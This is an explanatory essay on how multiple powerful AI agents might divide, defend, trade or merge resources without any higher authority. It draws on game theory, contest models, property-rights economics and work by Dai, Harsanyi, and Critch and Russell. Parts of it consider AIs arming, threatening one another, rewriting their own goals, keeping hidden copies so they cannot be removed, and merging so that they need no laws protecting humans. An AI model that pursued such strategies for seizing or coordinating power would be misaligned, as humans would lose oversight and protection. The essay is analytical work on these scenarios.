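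Suppose A, B and C share a stock of size 1, and any two of them can seize all of it at no cost. No division is stable, because at least one agent must hold a share, and the other two can take it and split it. If A and B have half each, C can offer A 0.6 to change sides and keep 0.4. B, which now has nothing, can then offer C 0.5 to abandon A, and so on without end.

Now suppose a seizure destroys a fraction k of the stock. Two attackers would have 1 − k to share, so they gain only if they hold less than 1 − k beforehand. Under an equal split, each pair holds 2/3, so the split is stable if k is at least 1/3. No other division is stable at a lower k, because the two poorest agents never hold more than 2/3 between them.

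The same reasoning applies to n agents when any m of them can seize the stock. The poorest m agents hold at most m/n of it, and exactly m/n under an equal split. With an equal split, they gain nothing from a seizure if the share that survives it, 1 − k, is no more than m/n. Larger groups already hold more, so they have even less to gain. A stable division therefore exists only if k is at least 1 − m/n. If any 51 of 100 agents can overpower the rest, a seizure must destroy at least 49 per cent of the stock to deter them. The minimum is 10 per cent if it takes 90 agents and 98 per cent if it takes two.

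War must be more destructive to deter attacks on an unequal division than on an equal one. In the three-AI story, Deep-2 gets 50 per cent and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25 per cent each. If any two of the three could seize everything, Agent-4 and Elara-3 would gain by attacking Deep-2 unless the war destroyed at least half of what they were fighting over. Whether an attack in space would destroy that much depends on how hard it is to take distant territory.

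### Which coalitions last

These calculations assume that the attackers can trust each other to share what they take. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin dropped this assumption in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group with more than half the total can eliminate everyone else. The survivors share the resources in proportion to their power, but they cannot make a binding promise not to eliminate each other next.

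Suppose three agents have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join, so all three survive. If a fourth agent with 10 units arrives, the original three together have 12 of the 22 units. They can eliminate the newcomer and then live together as before, so the strongest agent loses everything. If the newcomer had more than 12 units, it would eliminate the other three.

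The ability to make binding promises helps two agents avoid a war, but among three agents it could therefore leave one worse off. The agents with 3 and 4 units leave the agent with 5 alone only because they cannot trust each other. If they could bind themselves to share what they took, they could safely eliminate the agent with 5.

Power is fixed in this model, but in reality an agent that captures factories and energy becomes stronger. In the "pillage games" of the economist J. S. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006), a group's power grows with its membership and its members' wealth, and any group can rob a less powerful one with certainty and without losses. Agents that would neither gain nor lose from a robbery stay out of it.

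In *Majority rule with dollar voting*, Jordan (2003) studied the version where wealth is the only source of power. He found that the core contains only extreme divisions, where one agent owns everything or two own half each. He also found a larger set of divisions that could last if agents think ahead. For three agents, this set includes a split of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the same split as in the three-AI story.

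If one agent holds 50 per cent of the stock and two others hold 25 per cent each, the largest is strong enough to rob one of the others and then, with 75 per cent, the last. If the last agent foresees this, it helps defend the first victim, and together the two match the attacker's strength. This balance depends on both of them seeing the danger in time.

The collection is what game theorists call a stable set. No division in the set would give way to another one in it, and every division outside the set would give way to one inside. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, examined such sets for three agents, where each agent's power is its wealth plus its own fixed strength. When fixed strength matters much more than wealth and no agent is too strong, the only stable set consists of the three divisions in which two agents take half each and the third gets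 nothing. Moderate differences in strength do not change these shares, but large ones leave no stable set.

Extra strength does not always bring extra wealth in these games. If the third agent has neither strength nor wealth, a division between the other two is stable only if they have equal total power, so the one with less fixed strength must own more. If the difference in strength is worth 40 per cent of the stock, the stronger agent gets 30 per cent and the weaker gets 70 per cent. *The curse of wealth and power* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2004) describes another model in which a more powerful agent need not be richer.

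Jordan and Obadia proved in *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) that when a group's size matters more than its wealth, no stable set treats all agents alike if there are four of them or any larger even number. Rowat and Kerber proved in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (2014) that if power does not depend on who the agents are and the core is not empty, the core includes every division in which one agent owns everything.

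These results are bleak partly because robbery in the models uses up no resources and always succeeds. If robbery instead destroys enough of the stock, an equal division can be stable even among agents that think only one step ahead.

### Trading near for far

The agents discussed so far all want the same thing. When agents want different things, each can often get more than half of what it wants.

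Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a contest between people who want to preserve wild ecosystems and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side has an even chance of winning full control of the future. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat is worth nothing, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the first group cares about least. Tomasik suggests this might be worth 60 to each side.

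He also works through a case in which the conservationists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. The trade-off is curved, so the conservationists lose little from their first concessions. Nash's rule then gives them about 88 and their opponents about 34, compared with 80 and 20 from fighting. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives almost the same result.

Dividing resources by location offers an especially large gain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a majority that wants a good society of a familiar kind and a minority that wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Tomasik estimates that the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars and the supercluster around it about 200 trillion. Even a minority confined to the supercluster would therefore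 give up at most 0.2 per cent of the stars there.

Agents with linear value can also gain from such a trade, as long as they value places differently. Suppose A values the near region at 90 and the far region at 10, and B's values are the reverse. If each takes half of both regions, each gets 50. If A takes the near region and B takes the far one, each gets 90.

Two problems make the swap harder to arrange. B needs some nearby material to build its probes, so the two may compete for the near region at first. Once B controls hundreds of times as many stars as A, A has to rely on B not to come back and take A's stars too. Tomasik expects a division to be easiest before the first probes leave. After that, each round of talks at a congress in the centre of the supercluster would take about 110 million years.

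Agents could also trade different kinds of resources. In another of his examples, an agent that makes paperclips wants planets rich in iron, while an agent that runs simulations of happy minds wants stars for their energy. Forethought adds that agents could trade because they differ in how long they are willing to wait and in how willing they are to take risks, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. It expects trades based on different forecasts to become rarer, since superintelligent advisers may agree about the facts.

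The gains from trade could be small between agents that value resources linearly and want to use the same ones in very specific ways. A single use can sometimes serve two goals, like a society that is both blissful and wise, but even a use that gave two equal parties everything they wanted would only double what each gets from its own half. Forethought doubts that such uses are common. It also points out that similar values do not guarantee a good trade. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

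A use of the stock that serves two agents at once can change how much each one gets. Tomasik considers a paperclip maker with twice the power of a staple maker, which would suggest a split of two thirds to one third. If staples can be designed with paperclips inside them, the staple maker can offer to use that design in return for more than a third.

Some agents might not want to compromise. Suppose an agent wants to turn all the matter it gets into one brain, and thinks a brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half of the matter is then worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so the agent prefers a coin toss for everything. It would need a guaranteed share of about 71 per cent to give up the toss. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

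### Goods that several agents value

Agents may also share a minor goal while their main goals differ. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each wants to fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values. They all also value something else, such as flourishing civilisations, but only a thousandth as much per unit of resources. If each acts independently, they all simulate themselves. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off.

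The gain depends on the number of owners. A group of n equal owners benefits from switching only if each values the shared good more than 1/n as much as its private good. The million owners in the example easily meet this condition, but three AIs would each have to value the shared good more than a third as much as their private one. This kind of trade may therefore be worth little to a few powerful agents with very different goals.

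Large groups have a different problem because each member would prefer that the others contribute. Forethought considers a contract among 1,000 people that takes effect only if 90 per cent of them sign. Each signer gives up 1 unit and gets shared goods worth 9, but the contract takes effect only about a third of the time because people hold out, hoping it will succeed without them. Requiring every signature removes this temptation, but then a single refusal stops the contract from taking effect. Three AIs could all agree to sign more easily than a million people could.

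An agent that expects such a contract and can rewrite its own goals could also make itself stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask it to contribute. If every agent did this, nobody would fund the good. Forethought prefers a government that can tax its citizens, though the most powerful agents would have to build it themselves.

The conclusion also depends on how agents value the goods. People today seem to spend a fairly fixed share of their money on causes, whatever a good cause costs. Agents who did the same would not spend more on a shared good because others matched their contributions. If private goods have diminishing value, dividing resources among many owners who cannot coordinate may reduce spending on the shared good, because one owner runs out of worthwhile private uses sooner than many owners do.

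### How threats change a bargain

The differences in values that make trade possible also make threats possible. In the earlier example with 100 units, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and Nash's rule gives A 60. If A can commit to fighting in a way that lowers the value of war by 20 units for B and 4 for itself, war is worth 46 to A and 10 to B, and Nash's rule gives A 68. The threat makes war worse for both sides, but A gains 8 units because it makes war much worse for B.

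Forethought describes a crueller version, in which Alice threatens to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them and she does not. If Bob gives in, some of his resources go to uses he does not value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he considers the world worse than if she had never existed. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

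Carrying out threats could cancel the gains from trade even if it used few resources. Suppose that, in Bob's view, one unit of resources can be used to do as much harm as a hundred units spent on his favourite thing would do good. If agents spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats against him, the harm outweighs the good that the other 99 per cent could do.

Cooperation on shared goods may make agents easier to threaten. Forethought notes that when a group has a common goal, one threat can target something they all hate. It does not expect this to leave the group worse off overall by the group's own standards. Agents that care mainly about preventing bad outcomes may disagree, since they bear the risk without sharing much of the benefit. A law against threats would help, but Forethought is not sure that all the parties would accept one or that it would last.

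## How property can be held with no authority to enforce it

After agents agree on a division, each has to keep its share. Inside a country, courts and police protect most property, so owners rarely think about the effort and resources this takes. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) argued that people begin to treat things as property when the benefits outweigh the effort and resources needed to define and defend their claims.

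### When ownership pays for itself

The main benefit of property is that owners bear the consequences of what they do. Hunters who share a forest have little reason to spare an animal, because someone else will probably kill it. Demsetz drew on the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on the Montagnais hunters around Quebec. In the early seventeenth century they hunted mainly for food, and overhunting did little harm. Leacock found no sign of private land in that period. The fur trade then made the animals more valuable, and hunting intensified. By the early eighteenth century families had begun to hunt in separate territories, and an account from 1723 describes hunters marking their borders with crests on trees.

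The peoples of the southwestern plains did not develop similar rights. The animals there were worth less to traders and wandered over wide areas, so private hunting grounds would have taken more effort to maintain and brought in less.

Agents that could easily watch every asteroid and power plant could defend claims more easily, so Demsetz's theory implies that they would claim smaller and less valuable things. But easy monitoring could also make private ownership less necessary. Demsetz accepts that people who share land could agree to use it less if negotiating and policing took no resources. Several AIs might then run a star as common property and meter how much energy each one takes.

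*The Exchange and Enforcement of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1964) distinguishes the cost of exchanging goods from the cost of keeping control of them. AIs could probably make the cost of exchange very low, but monitoring is only part of keeping control, since a sensor that shows which agent took ore from an asteroid cannot get the ore back. Demsetz's owner expects the community to stop others from interfering, but the most powerful agents have no such community above them. They would have to retaliate against trespassers themselves, as the hunting families of Labrador did, and the weapons they need for this would use up some of the resources they protect.

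### The cost of arming

Economists study this kind of spending with contest models, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) review in *Economics of Conflict*. In the simplest version, each party's share of a prize equals its share of the total fighting effort, so a party that supplies 30 out of 100 units of weapons gets 30 per cent. This can mean either a 30 per cent chance of winning everything or a settlement that gives it 30 per cent of the prize, and the two are equally good for a party whose value is linear in the amount it receives.

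Nobody stays unarmed in this model, because a party whose rivals had no weapons could take the whole prize with a tiny force. Let V be the value of the prize, measured in units of effort, G one party's effort and S the total effort of all parties. One more unit of effort raises that party's share by (S − G)/S², which is worth V(S − G)/S². The party keeps adding effort until this gain falls to one unit, so V(S − G)/S² = 1. With n equal parties, S = nG, so each party's effort is V(n − 1)/n² and their total effort is V(n − 1)/n.

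If the prize is worth 100 units, two rivals each spend 25 on arms, which adds up to half the prize's value. Each wins 50 units on average, for a net gain of 25. Ten rivals each spend 9, which adds up to nine tenths of the prize's value and leaves each with an average net gain of 1 unit. If the ten had shared the prize equally without arming, each would have had 10.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The parties arm at the same time, meet only once, and cannot commit to holding back. Their weapons are equally good, and they lose what they spend whether they win or not. The prize stays the same size however much they spend, and nobody holds it at the start. Unclaimed stars fit this last assumption, so a race to reach them could waste resources in a similar way.

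The waste is much smaller if one party already holds the prize and defence is easy. If the holder would keep the prize nine times out of ten when forces are equal, then by the same reasoning each side spends 9 units, or 18 in total instead of 50. On average, the holder is left with 81 units and the attacker with 1.

Force can also be less decisive than the simplest version assumes. Garfinkel and Skaperdas raise each party's quantity of weapons to a power m before comparing the results. If m is 1, a party with twice its rival's weapons gets two thirds of the prize. If m is 0.2, it gets only 53 per cent. Extra weapons then bring little gain, so two equal rivals use up resources worth 10 per cent of the prize on weapons, instead of 50 per cent.

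Most of this spending can happen without a battle. Two agents may avoid war by making a deal, as in Fearon's argument, and still spend heavily on weapons because weapons improve the deal they get. Skaperdas (2005) shows in *Anarchy* that the amount depends on how they expect to divide the stock. Suppose A and B contest 100 units and a war would destroy 40 of them. If they divide the stock in proportion to their weapons, each spends 25 units on arms and has 25 left from its 50-unit share. Each would spend only 15 units on arms if they expected a war, because a war would leave less to compete for.

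Nash's rule works better here. It gives each agent what it could expect from war plus half of the 40 units that peace saves. Weapons then affect only how the other 60 units are divided, so each agent spends 15 on weapons and is left with 35. Skaperdas concludes that norms against using threats can save resources even without enforcement. In the models of *The Costs of Conflict*, cooperation also becomes more likely when a larger stock of arms would make a war more destructive.

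### When armed holdings last

Arming can be wasteful and still produce a lasting division of resources. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as any situation where parties can take and guard resources and no higher authority controls how they do it. He argues that anarchy can have a stable order, but only under certain conditions.

In his model, each side divides the resources of its territory between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how much territory each side holds. A side with more territory can support a larger force, so any advantage tends to grow. Whether the growth levels off depends on the decisiveness m. Suppose the share of its resources that A devotes to fighting is 1.1 times B's share. If m is 0.5, A ends up with 1.1 times as much territory as B. If m is 0.9, A ends up with 2.4 times as much. If m is 1 or more, no stable border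 exists, and A keeps gaining territory until it holds everything.

The two sides also fight harder when force is more decisive. If they are equally matched, each devotes a fraction m/(2 − m) of its resources to fighting, where m measures how decisive force is. This fraction is a third when m is 0.5 and 82 per cent when m is 0.9. Hirshleifer adds that each side needs a minimum income to survive, and heavy fighting can leave it with less.

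Anarchy breaks down if force is too decisive or incomes are too low. The result may be a hierarchy, or it may be what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move. Hirshleifer's book chapter of the same title gives the example of fish in the open sea, whose food moves too much to be worth defending.

An AI might need very little energy to survive, so the minimum income may matter less for AIs than for people or animals. Decisiveness could matter more. A cyberattack that disables all of a rival's computers at once would be highly decisive, while a slow siege of one fortified star system after another would not. So the same agents could have unstable holdings on Earth and stable ones in space.

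Agents may even remain unarmed if weapons are ineffective enough. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, considers two agents that produce something jointly and can also arm to claim a larger share of it. If they contribute equally and one moves 1 per cent of its resources from production to weapons, total output falls by half a per cent. That agent bears half the loss, or a quarter of a per cent of output, so arming is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's share by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If the first weapons would raise either agent's share by less than this, neither has a reason to arm.

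Unequal productivity makes this peace more fragile. If one agent's resources add three times as much to output as the other's, the less productive agent gives up less by arming. It will arm if moving 1 per cent of its resources into arms raises its share of output by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Skaperdas found that the two agents may still cooperate while one dominates the other, and that the agent whose resources are less valuable in production tends to have more power.

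In one of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, with m equal to 1, an agent four times as productive as its rival gets only a third of their combined output. The rival makes twice as many weapons because it gives up less production to make each one. This assumes that the productive agent is no better than its rival at making weapons, which may not be true of an AI whose general ability helps it with both. Skaperdas also warns that the less productive side does not always have the advantage in more general models.

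Differences in wealth can disappear in a similar way. Suppose A has 120 units of resources and B has 80, they are equally productive, and everything they produce is open to seizure. If m is 1, each puts 50 units into weapons. A then produces 70 units and B produces 30, but because their forces are equal, each ends up with 50. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. A treaty that gives A a larger share of the raw materials may therefore not give A a larger share of what the agents make from them.

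All of these balances last only if neither side would prefer to eliminate the other. War can look better than peace if it ends the need for weapons, as in Powell's example of costly deterrence. Skaperdas's 2005 survey gives a two-period example in which the choice depends on how patient the two sides are. In each period there are 100 units, and each side must spend 20 on arms, so a peaceful settlement leaves each with 30. A war in the first period would destroy another 20 units, leaving each side with 20 on average. But the winner would keep all 100 units in the second period, with no need for weapons. Before the war, each side can therefore expect an average of 50 units from the second period, compared with 30 under continued peace.

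War is therefore better for both sides if they value a unit in the next period at more than half a unit now. If the periods continued forever, more than a third would be enough. Patience makes cooperation harder here because the loser of a war cannot retaliate. It usually helps cooperation, because patient agents have more to lose from a rival's future retaliation. The argument assumes that one war can remove a rival for good, but an AI with hidden copies in many places would be hard to remove.

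### Leaving things with whoever holds them

Agents might avoid both fighting and repeated tests of strength by following a convention. Biologists study such conventions with the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s. Two animals meet over a resource, and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way if the other fights (dove). Two doves share the resource. Suppose the resource is worth 60 units, the loser of a fight suffers an injury equivalent to losing 100 units, and each fighter has an even chance of winning. Each fighter's average payoff is then half of 60 minus half of 100, or −20.

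| | The other fights | The other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −20 | 60 |
| Give way | 0 | 30 |

If the animals cannot tell their roles apart, neither pure strategy lasts. A dove does badly against a hawk, which always fights, but a second hawk does worse, so doves can spread in a population of hawks. Hawks can also spread in a population of doves, because doves are easy to exploit. The population settles at 60 per cent hawks, where hawks and doves both get 12 units on average.

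Suppose one animal already holds the resource, and everyone follows the rule that the possessor fights and the newcomer gives way. A newcomer that fights anyway gets −20 instead of 0, and a possessor that gives way gets 30 instead of 60. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so the rule holds without an authority to enforce it. If each animal is the possessor half the time, the average payoff rises from 12 to 30.

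The rule works because the harm from an injury in a fight is greater than the value of the prize. If that harm were only 40, a fight would be worth 10 to a newcomer, and the newcomer would no longer give way.

However, these payoffs do not favour the possessor. If everyone expected the newcomer to fight and the possessor to give way, a possessor that fought would get −20 instead of 0, and a newcomer that held back would get 30 instead of 60. This opposite rule is therefore just as stable. It would work poorly as property, though, because an agent would have little reason to build on a site it had to hand over to the next visitor.

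A defender's advantage can break the tie between the two rules. Let q be an agent's chance of winning a fight, V the value of the prize and C the cost of losing. An agent who is supposed to give way does better by fighting if q is more than C/(V + C), which is 62.5 per cent in the example. If possessors win 70 per cent of fights, newcomers win only 30 per cent and have no reason to break the usual rule that newcomers give way. Under the opposite rule, possessors would do better to fight, so that rule would collapse.

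By the same condition, possession would not protect an agent from a newcomer strong enough to win 70 per cent of fights. American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* describes evidence that many animals compare their own strength with their opponent's and withdraw if they expect to lose, so possession may not settle such contests. Possession also protects less when the prize is larger. If the prize were worth 900 units and a defeat still meant losing 100, a newcomer would fight with any chance of winning above 10 per cent. An agent that risks a few probes to gain a whole star system could be in this position.

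*Ownership and trade from evolutionary games* (Yee, 2003) presents models in which both ownership and trade emerge from anarchy as evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning that once nearly everyone uses them, they can keep a rare alternative from spreading. But agents that have never met may not share a convention, and they also need to agree on who the possessor is. One agent might think that a star belongs to whoever lands there first, and another that it belongs to whoever first announces a claim. Each could then see itself as the possessor and fight, even though both accept that possessors should keep what they have.

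### Trading what agents already own

Once ownership is settled, agents can trade to correct a poor initial division. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, resources end up in the same use whoever owns them at the start. Suppose A wants to build solar collectors that would be worth 30 units but would shade B's factories and cost B 50. If A has the right to build, B can pay it 40 not to, and both gain 10. If B has a right to the light, A would have to offer at least 50, so it does not build. The factories keep their light in both cases, but B is 40 units richer if it holds the right.

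The result gives little guidance on who should get what. Demsetz applied it to slavery, arguing that if slaves can buy their freedom, their labour goes to the same uses whether they or their owners first hold the rights to it, but wealth is distributed differently. He also noted that a large change in wealth can alter what people are willing to pay for, and so how they use resources. Block (1977), in *Coase and Demsetz on Private Property Rights*, objected that Coase's argument ignores psychic income, meaning satisfaction that brings in no money. An agent might refuse any offer for a star it wants to preserve, yet be unable to buy that star if a rival owned it.

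Agents without an enforcer face a more basic difficulty, because Coase's bargaining starts from rights that everyone already respects. Demsetz gives the example of a farmer who finds an engineer building a dam on land they own in common. The farmer would gladly pay the engineer to stop, but the engineer cannot promise that no one else will build the dam, because he has no right to keep others off the land. The farmer would have to bargain with everyone who could use the land. Similarly, B's payment to A would be wasted if a third agent could put up the collectors instead.

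A right that is recorded but not enforced is no better. Skaperdas's *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* describes the self-interested actors of standard economics as people who haggle hard over prices but never take what they want by force. In his example, Robinson has fish and the warrior princess Xena has coconuts. Economists usually ask how many fish she will accept for a coconut, and ignore the possibility that she hits him with the coconuts and takes the fish. If A could take B's 40 units and build the collectors anyway, B would have no reason to pay.

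Suppose instead that A and B arm to decide who controls the light, under the simplest contest model and with no trade afterwards. A has 30 units at stake and B has 50. Together they spend about 19 units on arms, and A wins three times in eight and then builds collectors that do more harm than good. Secure rights would prevent both the spending and the harmful construction, so the agents would gain from them. But this gain does not create the rights, because each agent would still prefer to take the light if it could do so using few resources.

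The possessor convention could provide rights of this kind for a factory or an asteroid, where everyone can see who is there. It gives less guidance about sunlight still on its way to two different users. For a resource like this, the agents would need a more detailed convention or an enforcer before they could trade.

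## When agents would merge into one

Agents that cannot agree on who owns what could merge into one. Wei Dai (2008) suggested in *trade or merge?* that two AIs could jointly build a third, give it a weighted average of their goals, and transfer everything they know and own to it.

Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one, based on a comparison with companies. Two firms that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged firm has to keep watching managers and staff who have aims of their own. AIs could merge by building a successor to pursue a goal they agreed on, and they would not need to keep watching it. They would only have to check it once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what program an existing AI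 runs.

Agents that can't build a successor might rewrite themselves instead. Dai suggests that a group could all adopt one combined goal, with a trusted outsider to check that everyone does so. Merging might stop when only two groups are left, because no outsider would remain to check them.

### What a merger would save

The largest saving could be in weapons. In the simplest contest model, two equal rivals each keep only 25 of the 100 units at stake. If they merged and the successor split the stock equally between their goals, each goal would get 50 units, less whatever went to defence against outsiders. The successor could also build one set of factories instead of two and do its research once.

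Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) adds the everyday costs of working with others to the reasons for merging. Human companies stop growing at some point because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. Many of these costs come from differences in values, such as the cost of auditing staff or of proving one's honesty to a buyer. A company whose workers were all AIs loyal to its chief executive would avoid these costs and could grow much larger. Merging would not remove coordination costs that have other causes, such as the years it takes for news to arrive from another star.

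A treaty that both sides kept would also save most of the matter and energy they would otherwise use for weapons. The case for merger therefore depends on how much more it would save than a treaty, and on what the agents can do together that they would not do apart.

A merger could also remove a protection for anyone outside it. Hanson once argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept peace among themselves using the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AIs able to combine their goals would not need such laws.

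### Why the goals would be added together

Dai's weighted average has a mathematical basis. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's goal has to be a weighted sum of its members' goals. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the conditions. Applied to a merger, they require A, B and the successor all to rank gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities. The successor must also respect any agreement between A and B. If both are indifferent between two options, so is the successor. If at least one prefers an option and the other has no objection, the successor prefers it too. Its utility W must then have the form

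W = aU<sub>A</sub> + bU<sub>B</sub> + c,

where U<sub>A</sub> and U<sub>B</sub> are the utilities of A and B, the weights a and b are positive, and c is a constant that makes no difference to its choices.

Since the successor is indifferent whenever A and B both are, its utility for an outcome can depend only on A's and B's utilities for that outcome. A, B and the successor each value a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their own utilities for the two. The successor's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of A's and B's, because no other kind of formula makes all these averages agree.

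Any formula other than a weighted sum can lead the successor to choose something that both A and B like less than another available option. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about building an AI to serve all of humanity, uses this point to defend weighted sums. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and they build a successor that maximises the number of paperclips times the number of staples. With 100 units of material, it makes 50 of each. Now suppose it could make 125 items by making only one product, because it would need only one kind of factory. A fair draw to decide the product would give A and B 62.5 items each on average, and both would prefer the draw if they value every additional item equally. The successor would refuse, because either result would leave one of the two numbers at zero and make their product zero.

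### The trap in a weighted sum

A weighted sum fails in a different way when two agents with linear value want different things from the same material. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants something else, and they have 100 units of material. They agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, perhaps because they expect this to give A 60 units and B 40. If the successor spends x units on paperclips, its utility is 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), or 40 + 0.2x. This is largest when x is 100, so the successor makes only paperclips. B would foresee this and refuse to merge.

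Equal weights don't solve the problem. The sum is then 50 however the successor divides the material, so it has no reason to prefer an even split to making only paperclips. If staples needed slightly less material, it would make only staples.

This is consistent with Harsanyi, because a split of 60 and 40 maximises a weighted sum, the one with equal weights. But every other split maximises that sum too, so the successor cannot determine from the weights alone which split its makers agreed on. The merger contract therefore has to include something besides the weights.

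A and B could fix the shares, so that the successor must spend 60 units on A's goal and 40 on B's. They could also hold a lottery that gives the successor A's goal with probability 0.6 and B's with probability 0.4. If value is linear, the lottery is better when specialising raises output. In the example with 125 items, the lottery is worth 75 items to A and 50 to B on average.

Fixed shares are useless to some agents. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines a paperclip maker and a staple maker that each get 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes their product, and nothing otherwise, so an even split would be worthless to both. A successor that added their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. A random draw between the two goals would suit both AIs.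 In a similar case discussed under the post on Harsanyi's theorem, each side has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, and a fair draw raises its chance of getting what it wants to 50 per cent.

If A and B still hold their resources when they draw, the loser can back out, as in Gatlen's lottery. If they first give everything to a successor that already adds their utilities, the successor has no reason to hold the draw, because it can pursue the goal more likely to win. They could instead lock their resources away under a simple mechanism that both have inspected, hold the draw, and only then switch on a successor with the winning goal.

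### A product that both agents value

A merger can do better than any split if the agents also value something in common. Suppose a division would give A 60 units of material and B 40, and each gets 1 unit of utility from each unit spent on its own favourite product. Both also value a third product at 0.8 per unit. If all 100 units of material go into that product, A and B each get 80 units of utility.

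Left to themselves, they would not make it. The table gives A's utility first and then B's.

| | B makes the shared product | B makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the shared product | 80, 80 | 48, 88 |
| A makes its own | 92, 32 | 60, 40 |

Whatever the other agent does, A gets 12 more by making its own product, and B gets 8 more by making its own. They therefore end up with 60 and 40, although both would prefer 80 each. After a merger, neither would exist as a separate agent that could hold back its material.

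The weighted sum works well here. If the weights add up to 1, the shared product is worth 80 to the successor, and A's product is worth 100 times A's weight. The successor therefore makes the shared product as long as A's weight is between 0.2 and 0.8, so A and B have little reason to argue about the exact weight.

The shared product can be useful even if the agents value it less. If each unit is worth 0.55 to each agent, putting everything into it would give each 55, which is less than A gets from the division. But if the successor puts 80 units into it and 20 into A's own product, A gets 64 and B gets 44. Weights alone can't produce this mixture, so the contract would have to specify it.

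Such products may be rare, because a few AIs with unrelated goals might find nothing they all value highly enough. The same may be true of the shared goods Forethought describes.

### When the agents expect different things

Mongin and Pivato explain that Harsanyi's result holds only if everyone uses the same probabilities. If A and B differ in both goals and beliefs, then except in special cases, no successor with one set of beliefs and one fixed utility function can respect everything they agree on.

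In an example from Dai, two AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. Acting separately, each would try its guess, because the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance. It would leave the safe alone, because a try would have an expected value of only 1.35. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

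Andrew Critch worked out what the successor should do instead in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the idea with a cake in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide the cake between them. Each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

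A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights cannot follow this plan. Whatever the colour, it halves the cake if Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds, and otherwise gives all of it to whoever has the larger weight.

Critch and Russell proved that under an efficient policy (one that can't be made better for one party without becoming worse for another), the weights have to change. The robot judges Alice's interests by her beliefs and Bob's by his, and it multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since seen. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, their ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and halving it scores 20, so she gets it all. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights stay the same, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

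Small differences in forecasting add up. Suppose A gave each of ten events a 60 per cent chance, B gave each a 50 per cent chance, and all ten happen. If their weights started equal, A's weight is now 86 per cent. After twenty such events it is 97 per cent. If A and B have linear value and want different products, B does even worse, because A's weight passes one half after the first event and from then on the successor spends everything it has left on A's goal.

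Both agents may accept such bets in advance because each expects to be the better forecaster. Critch and Russell note that the parties must still be willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. A full merger makes this easier, since the losing side has already handed over everything it could fight with.

The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Tomasik hopes that very rational agents would mostly settle their disagreements about facts, which would leave little to bet on. The effect may matter more for the people who build the first powerful AIs. Critch and Russell worry that two nations unable to agree on a policy for a jointly owned AI will race to build separate ones. The nations would more readily accept a joint AI that each expects to be worth 27 than one worth 20.

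### Goals that nobody can read

Adding two agents' utility functions is possible only if the agents have them. Current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can point to a part of one that specifies its goals. The same might be true of future agents.

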